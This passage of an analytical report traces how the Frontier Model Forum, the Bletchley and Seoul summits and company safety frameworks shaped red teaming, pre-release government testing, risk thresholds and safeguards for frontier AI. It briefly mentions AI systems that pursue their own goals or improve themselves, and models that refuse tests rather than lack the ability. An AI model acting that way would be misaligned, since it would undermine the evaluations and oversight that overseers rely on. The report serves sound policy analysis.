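These descriptions are useful, though not all of the information was new. OpenAI had already summarised its results when it released GPT-4, and Google DeepMind's example came from an existing research paper. The exercises also had very different purposes, from finding rude replies in bulk to asking whether a model could help to make a biological weapon, and the Forum's definition is broad enough to cover both. The four companies did not agree on how many hours of testing are enough, who should do it, or which results should delay a release.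 Anthropic wrote in its case study that red teaming was still "more art than science".

The British government does not seem to have used the paper. Two days later it published its own guide, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which describes red teaming as observing a system from an adversary's perspective to learn how someone could compromise or misuse it. This is close in meaning to the Forum's definition but worded differently. The guide does not cite the Forum or include it among the organisations the government thanked for comments, which were mostly universities, think tanks and non-profits. However, the government showed the guide in advance to the companies that were about to publish safety policies, so the Forum's founders had a chance to comment separately.

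Two days was too short for officials to rewrite a long guide, so the lack of a citation is weak evidence about the paper's quality. The Forum had described the confusion over the term "red teaming" well, but its definition did not settle the matter. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, later gave its own definition in *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms*, describing red teaming as an evaluation method for finding vulnerabilities in generative models. The academic survey *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) quotes the Forum's observation that there was "a lack of clarity" about the term to support its own complaint that American policy was vague on this point.

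### Separate safety policies

In September 2023 Donelan asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before the summit. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did so on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The UK government also lists a policy from Inflection. The same seven companies had made voluntary commitments at the White House in July. The Forum published no joint policy, and three of the seven were not members at the time.

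The policies were supposed to cover nine topics, which the government set out in its guide:

1. responsible capability scaling, which means deciding in advance what level of risk is unacceptable and what to do if a model reaches it;
2. evaluations and red teaming;
3. reporting on models and sharing information;
4. security, including the protection of model weights;
5. ways for outsiders to report vulnerabilities;
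6. labels and other identifiers for AI-generated material;
7. research on the risks of AI;
8. prevention and monitoring of misuse;
9. control and auditing of training data.

Topics two to seven came from the July commitments, and the government added the other three. Under the first topic, which was the most demanding, a developer would set thresholds, commit to specific safeguards at each one, and prepare to pause development or deployment if those safeguards were not ready. Of the six companies, only Anthropic had published a policy of this kind, in September. The government described the guide as a potential menu for a very small number of developers and did not oblige anyone to follow it.

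A group of 15 researchers, including Ó hÉigeartaigh and Lannquist, quickly compared the six policies with the 42 practices in the guide. They gave a company two points if it clearly met a practice, one if it might have met it and none if it failed to, then converted the totals into percentages. At least two people checked each score.

| Company | Score | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|
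| Anthropic | 82% | Training data: it seems to have read the questions as being about users' data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | Capability scaling: its policy was still in preparation |
| Microsoft | 75% | Capability scaling: it referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | Capability scaling: it had not yet published its policy |
| Amazon | 58% | Reporting: no commitment to outside audits or to sharing more with governments |
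| Meta | 48% | Security of model weights and monitoring of misuse |

The researchers assessed what the companies had written, not what they did, so a company with sound practices could score badly if its reply was short. Anthropic also lost points it might otherwise have received because it misread one topic. But the policies also differed in substance. Meta released its models openly, which makes it much harder to protect the weights or to see how people use them. None of the six companies met the practice of letting outsiders examine training data or the practice of preparing to withdraw a model quickly in the worst cases of misuse. All six met the practice of conducting safety research, but the reviewers thought that practice might be too vague to be useful.

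The Forum's four founders had the four highest scores, but the Forum was only three months old and is unlikely to have been the reason. On capability scaling, where a common position would have been most valuable, one founder had a policy, two were still writing theirs, and Microsoft relied on OpenAI, its business partner.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, judged in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) that none of the policies were "close to adequate", though some were much better than others. It considered most of the government's requests reasonable but thought they should have included one for independent risk assessments. The guide did call for outside evaluations, but those mostly establish what a model can do, and someone still has to judge whether the risk is acceptable.

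The chairs' summary of the session on developers' policies, which Donelan led, was also cautious. It said company policies were "just the baseline" and could not replace regulation, and that developers needed to improve them within months. Standardised benchmarks would have to come from trusted outside bodies, such as the planned British and American AI safety institutes. The Forum had made standardised evaluations one of its aims in July, but on this account governments would rely on outside bodies for them.

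### The testing arrangement of 2 November

The agreement on testing came out of Sunak's meeting on the second day. The statement in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists Britain, the United States, eight other countries and the European Union, but not China, which attended the summit. The companies listed are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Inflection, Mistral and xAI have never belonged to the Forum, so companies did not have to be members to take part.

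The participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society. They agreed that tests should happen both before and after release. Developers remained responsible for testing their own models, while governments acknowledged a growing role in ensuring that outsiders tested them too. Governments also planned to build their own expertise, share results with one another where it was safe, and work towards common standards. Britain's new AI Safety Institute intended to have a testing process ready for models due for release in 2024.

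The statement contains no promise by any company to hand over a model. It does not specify how long before a release the testers would get access, what they could do with the model, whether they could publish their findings, or what would happen if they found something dangerous. The British government knew that these details mattered, because it had discussed most of them in its guide six days earlier. The guide recommended giving outside evaluators enough time, versions of the model without safeguards, and a secure way to fine-tune it (train it further for a particular purpose). It also recommended letting them discuss their results, with exceptions for sensitive information.

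The division of labour between governments was also vague. Each government would see to the testing of models developed "within their countries", working with others where appropriate. Most of the companies at the meeting were American, so this wording gave the British institute no clear claim to test their models first. However, governments remained responsible for protecting their citizens from models deployed on their territory.

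The UK government described the result in firmer terms, saying that the countries and companies "have agreed to collaborate" on testing. Its press release said the result marked a move away from leaving decisions about safety "solely with the companies". That was a fair description of the ambition but overstated the text, since the companies kept control of their models and governments gained no power to demand them.

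### What became of the access

Some developers had made more specific promises outside the statement. In June 2023, Sunak had announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had committed before the summit to letting the British institute evaluate their latest models before release. These four companies had founded the Forum, but the British government had obtained the commitments, and there is no sign that the Forum negotiated them.

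In late April 2024 Politico reported that three of four major developers had not yet given the institute the pre-release access they had agreed to, a finding Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* repeated a month later. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before deployment was a good idea but very difficult to do. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies having to satisfy a different body in every country, and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

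Both explanations were self-interested, but they also followed from gaps in the Bletchley statement. Nobody had settled how testing would work in practice, and a company that preferred to deal with its own government could point to the wording about where models were developed. The institute was new and still building its methods. Politico's count may also have been slightly wrong, because tests of unreleased models are usually confidential and companies may not be free to discuss them. When Computer Weekly asked the British ministry about the missing access, a spokesperson did not answer the question, replying that the agreements just reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

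Separate agreements filled some of the gaps. In August 2024 the American AI Safety Institute announced that Anthropic and OpenAI had each signed an agreement giving it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. These agreements were much closer than the summit statement to what the British government had wanted at Bletchley, because each company agreed directly with a government body to provide access to its own models.

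In February 2025 Peter Kyle, Donelan's successor, renamed the British institute the AI Security Institute. Fortune (2025) reported that he presented the change as a way to "unleash AI and grow the economy" while protecting the public. The institute kept testing models but put more emphasis on security threats and crime. In 2026 it still needs developers' consent to test their models, because Britain has not passed a law requiring them to submit models before release. The largest American developers now allow such testing fairly regularly, but a company can refuse, limit or delay access.

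Access is also useful only if a bad result can change a company's plans. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that a panel of reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near dangerous thresholds. An AI safety institute can still tell such a company that its model is dangerous, but it now has less to hold the company to.

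### Access and vocabulary

There is a strong case that the Forum mattered little on testing. Only Anthropic can let an outsider test an unreleased version of Claude, so a promise from the Forum would have had no effect without Anthropic's consent. The British government understood this and went to each company.

The argument does not fully excuse the Forum. Although an association cannot itself give testers access to its members' models, it can make access a condition of membership. The Forum already requires members to support third-party evaluations. It could have specified that this meant early access for government institutes, or drafted a standard agreement for them to use. Either step would have dealt with some of the practical problems that delayed testing after Bletchley. There is no sign that the Forum took either step in time to help.

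The main evidence for an earlier and less visible influence is the word "frontier". In its October guide, the British government defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This is so similar to the founders' July definition, abilities beyond those "currently present in the most advanced existing models", that chance is an unlikely explanation. British officials may have adapted the Forum's definition, or both may have drawn on a common source. By adding "match", the officials sensibly included existing models, which the founders' version had excluded. The timing also fits, since Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, about six weeks after the Forum's launch.

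However, the idea was already circulating. The White House commitments, made five days before the Forum's launch, applied mainly to models beyond the current industry frontier. Earlier in July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, including employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published a widely read paper on regulating "frontier AI", which the British government cites in the guide. The Forum's founders also had their own contacts with officials and could use the term with them. The Forum probably helped make the term respectable and may have supplied part of a definition, but the summit would most likely have been about frontier AI even without the Forum.

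A shared vocabulary can still have practical effects. The British government concentrated on the most capable models, which limited its requests to a handful of companies and directed attention to weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. This focus suited the Forum's founders, who were already working on those risks. It also meant that they received the government's most demanding requests, including a request to set thresholds at which they would stop.

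## Seoul, May 2024: commitments signed company by company

Before the Bletchley summit, the British government asked leading developers what they would do if a model became too dangerous, and only Anthropic had a finished policy. In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such a policy.

### What the companies promised

The full text, the UK and South Korean governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered commitments grouped under three outcomes:

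1. Companies effectively identify, assess and manage risks when they develop and deploy frontier models (commitments I to V).
2. Companies are accountable for safe development and deployment. They keep to the first five commitments, give particular people responsibility for them and provide enough resources (VI).
3. Companies are appropriately open about their approach with outsiders, including governments (VII and VIII).

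Most of the substance is under the first outcome. A company must assess its frontier models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. It must set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless it reduces them, explain how it chose these thresholds, and give examples of intolerable situations. It must also describe its safeguards and its procedure for a model that reaches a threshold. If no safeguards can keep the risk below the threshold, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

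This promise is strongly worded, but each company sets the threshold, assesses the model and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. Companies should take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments as appropriate, but nobody else has to approve the result. They may also change their approach later if they explain the change publicly. A company with a model close to a threshold could therefore raise the threshold and still comply with the pledge's wording.

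On 22 May, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to develop proposals for common risk thresholds with companies, civil society and academics before the French summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, explained that companies would set the level of risk beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would decide where risks became severe. The announcement does not mention the Forum, although an industry body could have been a useful partner in this work. Some press coverage instead gave the impression that the companies would share a single set of thresholds. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), for example, referred to "agreed-upon thresholds" to be decided in France.

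Under the third outcome, companies can withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share more detail with trusted actors, such as the government of the country where they are headquartered. For all six Forum members, that country is the United States. Britain co-hosted the summit but gained no special claim to their information. Companies must also explain how outsiders are involved in assessing their risks, "if at all", so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

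The easiest promise to check is the one with a date. Each company had to publish its safety framework by the Paris summit.

The signatories also affirmed a list of existing best practices, including red teaming, protecting model weights and labeling AI-generated material. Information sharing appears only in this list, where the companies promised "to work toward" it. They did not specify what they would share, with whom or by when.

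### The signatories

The UK government added four companies to the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, bringing the total to 20. MLex (2025) identified the four as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai.

| Country | Forum members | Other first signatories | Added in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | IBM, Inflection AI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
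| China | None | Zhipu.ai | 01.ai, MiniMax |
| South Korea | None | Naver, Samsung Electronics | None |
| United Arab Emirates | None | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | None |
| Canada | None | Cohere | None |
| France | None | Mistral AI | None |

All six members of the Forum signed the commitments, each in its own name. The text of the commitments does not mention the Forum or any other industry body. Ten of the first 16 signatories were not Forum members.

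Dealing with companies one by one also let the hosts include a Chinese developer, Zhipu, which signed the company pledge. China's government took part in the Seoul discussions but did not sign the ministers' statement on shared thresholds. A joint promise from the Forum would have covered six American companies, and the hosts would still have had to approach the other ten.

The length of the list is a little misleading, however, because the commitments apply only to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Several signatories, such as IBM and Samsung, probably had no such model in May 2024, so the pledge required little of them unless they caught up with the leaders.

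Individual companies also made a second, looser pledge in Seoul. According to *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements*, 14 companies, including six that had not signed the main commitments, promised to work with governments and one another on AI safety and international standards.

The UK government's press release on the main commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, includes more than 20 statements from companies, academics and non-profits. One is from Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, who called the commitments "a significant step forward" and offered to help "turn the commitments into practice". The Forum's six members each supplied a separate statement, and none mentioned the Forum. Anthropic's came from Michael Sellitto, who now also represents the company on the Forum's operating board.

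### Amazon and Meta join the Forum

Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on 20 May 2024, the day before the announcement in Seoul, according to the dated list in the Forum's *Publications*. Neither the companies nor the Forum connected the two events.

The Frontier Model Forum said in its announcement that Amazon and Meta would bring experience and expertise, and that it was "uniquely suited" to finding shared problems and practical solutions. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, said membership would let Meta continue its work on an open and safe AI ecosystem alongside others in the industry, and emphasised best practices that would keep Meta's own products and models safe. David Zapolsky, Amazon's general counsel and head of public policy, said Amazon wanted to work with the rest of the industry on the science, standards and best practices of safety. Companies usually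 give reasons like these for joining such a body, and the reasons would have been equally valid six months earlier or later.

Clegg and Zapolsky also gave their companies' statements on the Seoul commitments the next day. Zapolsky said the commitments were in many ways the culmination of a "multi-year effort to establish global norms", and Clegg hoped international initiatives would be streamlined further.

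Amazon and Meta had already made voluntary commitments at the White House and published safety policies before Bletchley, so they did not need the Forum to take part in such agreements. The Seoul text was also almost certainly close to final by 20 May, because 16 companies in six countries had to approve it. Amazon and Meta may have influenced the text, but they are unlikely to have done so as members of the Forum.

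Meta and Amazon's entry made the Forum more representative, especially because of Meta's open models. MediaPost's *Meta And Amazon Join Frontier Model Forum For AI Safety* reported critics' familiar complaint that the Forum's goals lacked specifics.

### Where the text came from

No official or company employee appears to have published an account of how the commitments were drafted, but the UK government's press release offers some clues. South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, said the companies had established the commitments "in collaboration with" the two governments. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, thanked the governments for their leadership in "developing a framework". Lee thus gave the larger role to the companies and Gomez to the governments, while nobody credited the Forum with any part of the text. Such polite statements do not settle who wrote it, but they suggest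 that the companies and governments negotiated it directly.

The closest earlier document is the guide that the UK government published before Bletchley, in particular its chapter on responsible capability scaling.

| Subject | British guide, October 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Define them by specific, testable observations on which different observers would agree | Make it possible to assess whether a model has crossed them |
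| Safeguards | Commit to specific ones at each threshold, then assess the remaining risk | Explain how the company will choose them, and proceed only if the remaining risk stays below the threshold |
| If safeguards are not enough | Prepare to pause development or deployment | In the extreme, do not develop or deploy the model at all |
| Informing governments | Tell them when a model reaches a threshold, and again before deployment | Share more detailed information with them as appropriate |
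| Outside checks | Use external verification, such as independent audits | Explain how outsiders are involved, if at all |

The steps come in the same order, and some of the vocabulary is the same, such as "residual risk" for the risk that remains after safeguards. The Seoul text's definition of frontier AI evidently follows the British government's, which is nearly identical, whereas the Forum was still using its founders' narrower wording when Amazon and Meta joined.

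The promise to stop is firmer in the Seoul commitments than in the guide, but the provisions that would help outsiders check it are weaker. The guide only offered suggestions, though, and it is easier to recommend independent audits than to get 16 companies to promise them.

Companies and researchers had developed much of this approach before the British government wrote it down. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that it introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Anthropic published the first one in September of that year, called the Responsible Scaling Policy. The British government said its guide, published the following month, described practices that some companies had already adopted, along with others that researchers were considering.

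OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which made both deployment and further development depend on the risk left after safeguards. The fourth Seoul commitment works in much the same way. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, said the commitments would encourage wider use of safety practices "like the Preparedness Framework".

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the announcement in Seoul. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) presented it as a way to address future risks from more powerful models. The framework sets "critical capability levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported that the company planned to discuss it in Seoul.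 The framework probably came too late to shape the text of the pledge, but Google could sign knowing it had already done much of what the pledge required.

These three companies were the only signatories with detailed policies before the summit, according to an earlier version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All three policies used capability thresholds and set conditions for halting development or deployment. The three companies all belonged to the Forum, but each had written its policy separately. The other 13 signatories in effect promised to write similar policies.

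The list of best practices comes instead from the White House commitments of July 2023. The promise to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights" matches the earlier wording, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). The promise on information sharing is much shorter than the 2023 version, which specified subjects such as dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, as Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* records. The Seoul version also lacks the earlier promise to set up or join a forum, which the founders had fulfilled with the Frontier Model Forum, although the promise on information sharing was the best place to mention an industry body.

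The Forum's publications were probably not the source of the commitments. Its publications list includes only two issue briefs from before the summit, the paper on red teaming and one on measuring the computing power used in training. It published its first brief on the components of safety frameworks in November 2024 and its first on thresholds in February 2025. The Forum's staff may have commented on drafts privately, or its members may have compared notes at meetings. But the published evidence suggests that British officials worked from their own guide and the White House commitments, while individual companies supplied the original ideas and negotiated the wording.

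### The objection that the pledges were unenforceable

The Financial Times noted on the day that it was unclear how anyone would hold a company to account for breaking its commitments (reproduced as *Big AI companies sign safety pledge*, 2024). Jamie Moles of the cybersecurity company ExtraHop told Infosecurity Magazine that the agreement felt like "a classic case of empty promises" and called for clear rules to hold businesses accountable. He also complained that the principles were vague, which is a little unfair because the text includes a halt clause and a deadline, but he was right about accountability.

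*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a more detailed criticism. Its author thought the pledge was about the best available short of all the companies adopting a specific policy, but pointed out that it did not settle where the thresholds should be or whether the safeguards were sufficient. A company could publish an almost meaningless framework, and people might not notice. The author also regretted that the pledge left out models used only inside the company that built them, a real omission because the British government had mentioned harm from internal deployment in its guide.

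Donelan defended the voluntary approach, telling the Financial Times that the agreements made at Bletchley had been working, so the new ones would "continue to pay dividends". This was optimistic, given the delays in pre-release access that Politico had reported a month earlier. She also argued that it was too early for legislation because the government needed to understand the risks better. If it had started on a law the year before, she said, "by the time it came out, it would probably be out of date".

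Her second argument is better. Lawmakers in 2023 would have struggled to write good technical thresholds, and companies can revise a framework much faster than a parliament can amend a statute. But a law can require companies to set, publish and keep to their own thresholds, while leaving the technical details to be updated.

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, largely accepted the objection. He welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models and the steps towards transparency, but said the commitments would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". He still considered the commitments an important step towards international governance. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said they would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

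California legislators later took this approach in Senate Bill 53 of 2025. The bill, which METR quotes, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers, among other things, how it defines and assesses its thresholds. The developer still chooses its own thresholds, as it did under the Seoul commitments, but in California it has a legal duty to follow its framework.

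## From pledge to practice: safety frameworks and information sharing

Under the Seoul commitments, each company had to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, but it could decide most of the contents itself, including which risks to cover, where to set its thresholds, how to test models against them and how far to involve outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum has written at length about all of these choices. In its annual report, the Forum claims "a key role in pioneering" safety frameworks, and it describes its members' agreement on sharing information as the first of its kind. If the Forum has changed how its members behave, the evidence should be in their safety frameworks or their information sharing.

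### Two briefs before the Paris summit

The Forum first gave advice on the contents of a framework on 8 November 2024, about three months before the deadline. The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* has five components, and footnotes link each one to the Seoul commitments:

1. Risk identification: the company works out how its models could contribute to severe harm, above all through cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
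2. Thresholds: it defines the capabilities or levels of risk at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and explains its choice.
3. Assessment: it describes how and when it will test whether a model has reached a threshold, for example before deployment or whenever the relevant capabilities have grown two-, four- or sixfold.
4. Mitigation: it describes the safeguards for each threshold and commits to restricting development and deployment if it has no effective ones.
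5. Governance: it explains how it makes sure that staff follow the framework, how it may change the framework and what outsiders contributed.

The Forum's text adds little to the Seoul commitments, although its testing intervals are more concrete than anything in them. Its wording is softer in one place. The Seoul signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the threshold, while the Forum asked for "appropriate action such as restricting further development and public deployment" until the company had effective safeguards.

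The Forum noted that all existing frameworks contained such a commitment. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found in 2026 that four members had later weakened or dropped that commitment. This apparently did not breach the Forum's membership rules.

For the five components, the Forum drew on the Seoul text, its members' published frameworks and expert advice, and it credited METR with early thinking on the subject. It also cited the policy of Magic, an American start-up outside the Forum. Two months earlier, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), by other researchers, had offered governments, academics and civil society a way to grade company frameworks.

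The second brief came out on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) is a comparison of four ways to set a threshold:

- A compute threshold is an amount of computing power used in training. It is easy to measure, but developers have learned to get more ability out of less computing, so a small model may be dangerous and a large one harmless. The Forum would use it only as a first filter.
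- A risk threshold combines the probability of a harm with its size. Aviation regulators can limit the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they know from long experience how aircraft fail. AI developers have no comparable records.
- A capability threshold is something a model can do, such as giving clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen. Developers can test for an ability more easily than they can estimate a risk, but the test may miss how people would use the model after its release.
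- An outcome threshold starts from a disaster and the ways in which someone might use AI to cause it. The developer then tests whether its model would make one of these scenarios possible.

The Forum considered capability thresholds an effective compromise between thresholds based on computing power and those based on estimated risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already chosen capability thresholds for their frameworks. The Forum cited Meta's approach, published four days earlier, as an example of outcome thresholds.

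A company still drafting its framework on 7 February could have made little use of the brief. The Forum also did not propose a risk threshold, which might have helped the governments that had agreed in Seoul to develop proposals for common thresholds before the French summit. It wrote that setting limits on acceptable risk should follow a multilateral discussion.

### The technical reports

On 22 April 2025 the Forum began a series of longer reports on how to put frameworks into practice. In the introduction, it counted 12 developers with published frameworks and acknowledged "significant variation" in how they implemented them. The Forum wanted to support the development of standards and make companies' assurances easier to compare.

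The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) recommends frameworks especially for risks with four features: the model adds to the danger beyond what a search engine already does, the harm would be severe and widespread, there is a credible path to it, and it could be sudden or irreversible. For comparison, the Forum cites the British government's definition of a catastrophic event (more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage), but AI developers have not agreed on a common figure.

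The Forum believes three groups of risks meet these conditions: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks, and advanced autonomous behaviour, such as AI systems that pursue their own goals or rapidly improve themselves. Each member's framework covers at least two of the three. In November 2024 the Forum had found no broad consensus on including autonomous behaviour, so its members' views had moved closer together by June 2025.

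The report also distinguishes two thresholds that apply in sequence. A model reaches the first, an enabling capability threshold, when it could contribute to extreme harm if the developer released it without further safeguards. The developer then adds safeguards and applies the second threshold, which is whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer may train the model further or release it only if it is. This lets a company put off expensive safeguards until a model needs them, provided that its tests detect the dangerous capability in time.

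The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three kinds of assessment for detecting dangerous capabilities. In a relative assessment, the developer compares a new model with an older one it has already judged safe. If the new model does consistently worse on biology benchmarks, for instance, the developer may reasonably do no further assessment. This method requires few resources, but any mistake about the older model carries over to the new one.

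If the new model is better, the developer can do a bottleneck assessment. Experts identify a skill that most would-be attackers lack, such as laboratory technique, and the developer tests whether the model can supply it. The Virology Capabilities Test, which the Fund paid for, is useful for this step. If no bottleneck remains, the developer can simulate a large part of an attack by giving novices a harmless version of the main steps, letting only some of them use the model, and comparing the two groups' success rates.

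The Forum says that real assessments are often less orderly and that developers may run these tests in parallel. It also asks developers to distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that refuses to, the problem SecureBio encountered with ABC-Bench.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) groups the safeguards into five types:

- limiting what the model knows, for example by removing dangerous material from its training data;
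- training it to refuse harmful requests and to behave acceptably when it acts by itself;
- detecting suspicious use and intervening;
- controlling who may use the model and what it may connect to;
- helping governments and other organisations to defend themselves.

The Forum is frank about the weaknesses of these methods, and this candour is one of the best things about the series. Filtering the training data also removes knowledge that doctors and security specialists need, and a model may still piece together a dangerous procedure from harmless facts. Researchers can try to make a finished model "unlearn" something, but a small amount of extra training may restore the knowledge. Developers therefore use several safeguards together.

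The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) is more guarded. It lists three purposes that outsiders can serve. They can confirm a developer's work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning. They can test the robustness of its conclusions with their own methods, including attempts to break the safeguards. Or they can supply expertise the developer lacks.

All of this is sensible, but the Forum recommends outside assessment only "where appropriate" and does not specify when a developer needs it. It describes its members' current practices and notes that no prescribed standards exist. Oddly for a report on third parties, it even allows sufficiently independent employees of the developer to carry out some of the open-ended tests.

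The Forum is similarly cautious about access. It would give assessors only the minimum information they need, and there are good reasons to protect model weights and dangerous test results. But the British government had recommended in 2023 that evaluators get versions of models without safeguards, and almost two years later the Forum wrote only that access to a version with limited safety training may "potentially be helpful". It listed guidelines on access as future work.

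### One threshold in six frameworks

The Forum came closest to a common rule on biological weapons. In May 2025, its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* announced an emerging consensus on a core threshold called "non-expert uplift". A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly enable people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with their other available resources.

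The wording closely follows Anthropic's. Anthropic's October 2024 policy set a threshold at the point where a model could "significantly assist" people with a basic STEM background (science, technology, engineering or mathematics). It also listed the same three activities: obtaining, producing and deploying weapons. All the members' thresholds were public before the Forum's brief, which quotes them in an appendix. The table below summarises the thresholds closest to the Forum's, with the baselines from the Forum's brief and its report on risk taxonomy.

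| Framework | Whom the model would help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Forum's consensus | People with limited scientific expertise | Other available resources |
| Amazon | A non-expert, who could then reliably produce and deploy a weapon | Other publicly available research or tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic STEM background, funding and up to a year | Online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | An attacker with few resources, who could then more easily cause mass casualties | Not specified in the threshold |
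| Meta | Small groups of low or moderate skill | Existing tools, including other frontier models |
| Microsoft ("critical" level) | A low-skilled attacker using a known threat, or an expert developing a very dangerous new one | Currently available tools and information |
| OpenAI ("high" level) | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 |

The frameworks are clearly similar, but they classify attackers' skills differently. OpenAI describes a novice as having a basic technical background. Microsoft gives "STEM education" as an example of a medium-skilled attacker, and it covers medium-skilled attackers at its "high" level and low-skilled ones at its higher "critical" level. A model that helped a science graduate make a known weapon could therefore reach "high" at both companies, although only OpenAI would describe the graduate as a novice.

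The choice of baseline matters even more. Suppose that 5 in 100 novices could complete a dangerous laboratory task with the tools of 2021, 15 with everything available today, and 20 with a new model. The model quadruples the success rate relative to 2021 but raises it by only a third relative to today's tools, which a developer might not consider significant. If the developer released the model, it would become part of the baseline for the next one, so risk could build up through a series of small increases. The Forum calls this "risk creep". A fixed baseline avoids the problem, but it may make a careful developer responsible for dangers that others have already created.

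The Forum did not specify the baseline or define "significant", although it suggested that a common definition might be useful. It wanted developers to use its threshold mainly to decide on further assessments or safeguards, because advice from a model does not provide a laboratory or dangerous materials.

The brief gives more practical advice on evidence, recommending that developers assess several abilities together, such as expert-level scientific reasoning, help acquiring materials, and troubleshooting laboratory protocols, rather than rely on a single test. But the Forum admitted that nobody yet knew which combination of results showed that a model had crossed the threshold. Two members could therefore adopt the Forum's threshold word for word, test the same model, and disagree in good faith about whether it had crossed.

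### Safeguards that depend on competitors

A company's safeguards may also depend on what its rivals do. In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum set out its members' provisions for such cases side by side. OpenAI could adjust its requirements if another company had released a similarly capable system without comparable safeguards. It first had to confirm that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it had to announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. Anthropic had a similar provision, under which it would also press for regulation. Google wrote that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others did too.

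Amazon, Meta and Microsoft reached much the same result in a different way. They measured the danger of a new model against what was already available, so a rival's release could change how dangerous their own models appeared. All six members took competitors' conduct into account in some way.

These provisions are defensible because if one developer holds back a dangerous model while another releases an equivalent, the public gains little and the careful company loses customers. But when several companies have such provisions, a single careless release can loosen the requirements of all the others. No company can solve this problem alone, so an industry body is an obvious place to try.

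The Forum identified the difficulty and suggested that developers could commit to standards at least as strict as the field's current baseline. They would also share enough information about their safeguards for others to see what that baseline was. This would stop any one company from falling behind the rest, but it would not stop them all from lowering their standards together. A fixed minimum would be stronger, but an agreement among competitors on when to withhold products would raise antitrust questions. The Forum presented its suggestion as an option and did not report that any member had adopted it.

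### Did the Forum make the frameworks alike?

The Forum's own account does not support the word "pioneering". Its report on risk taxonomy dates the first frameworks to late 2023, before the Forum had published anything on the subject, and credits Anthropic, OpenAI and METR. The Forum's later brief on components refers readers to METR's study of existing policies for examples, so METR had also compared those policies before the brief appeared.

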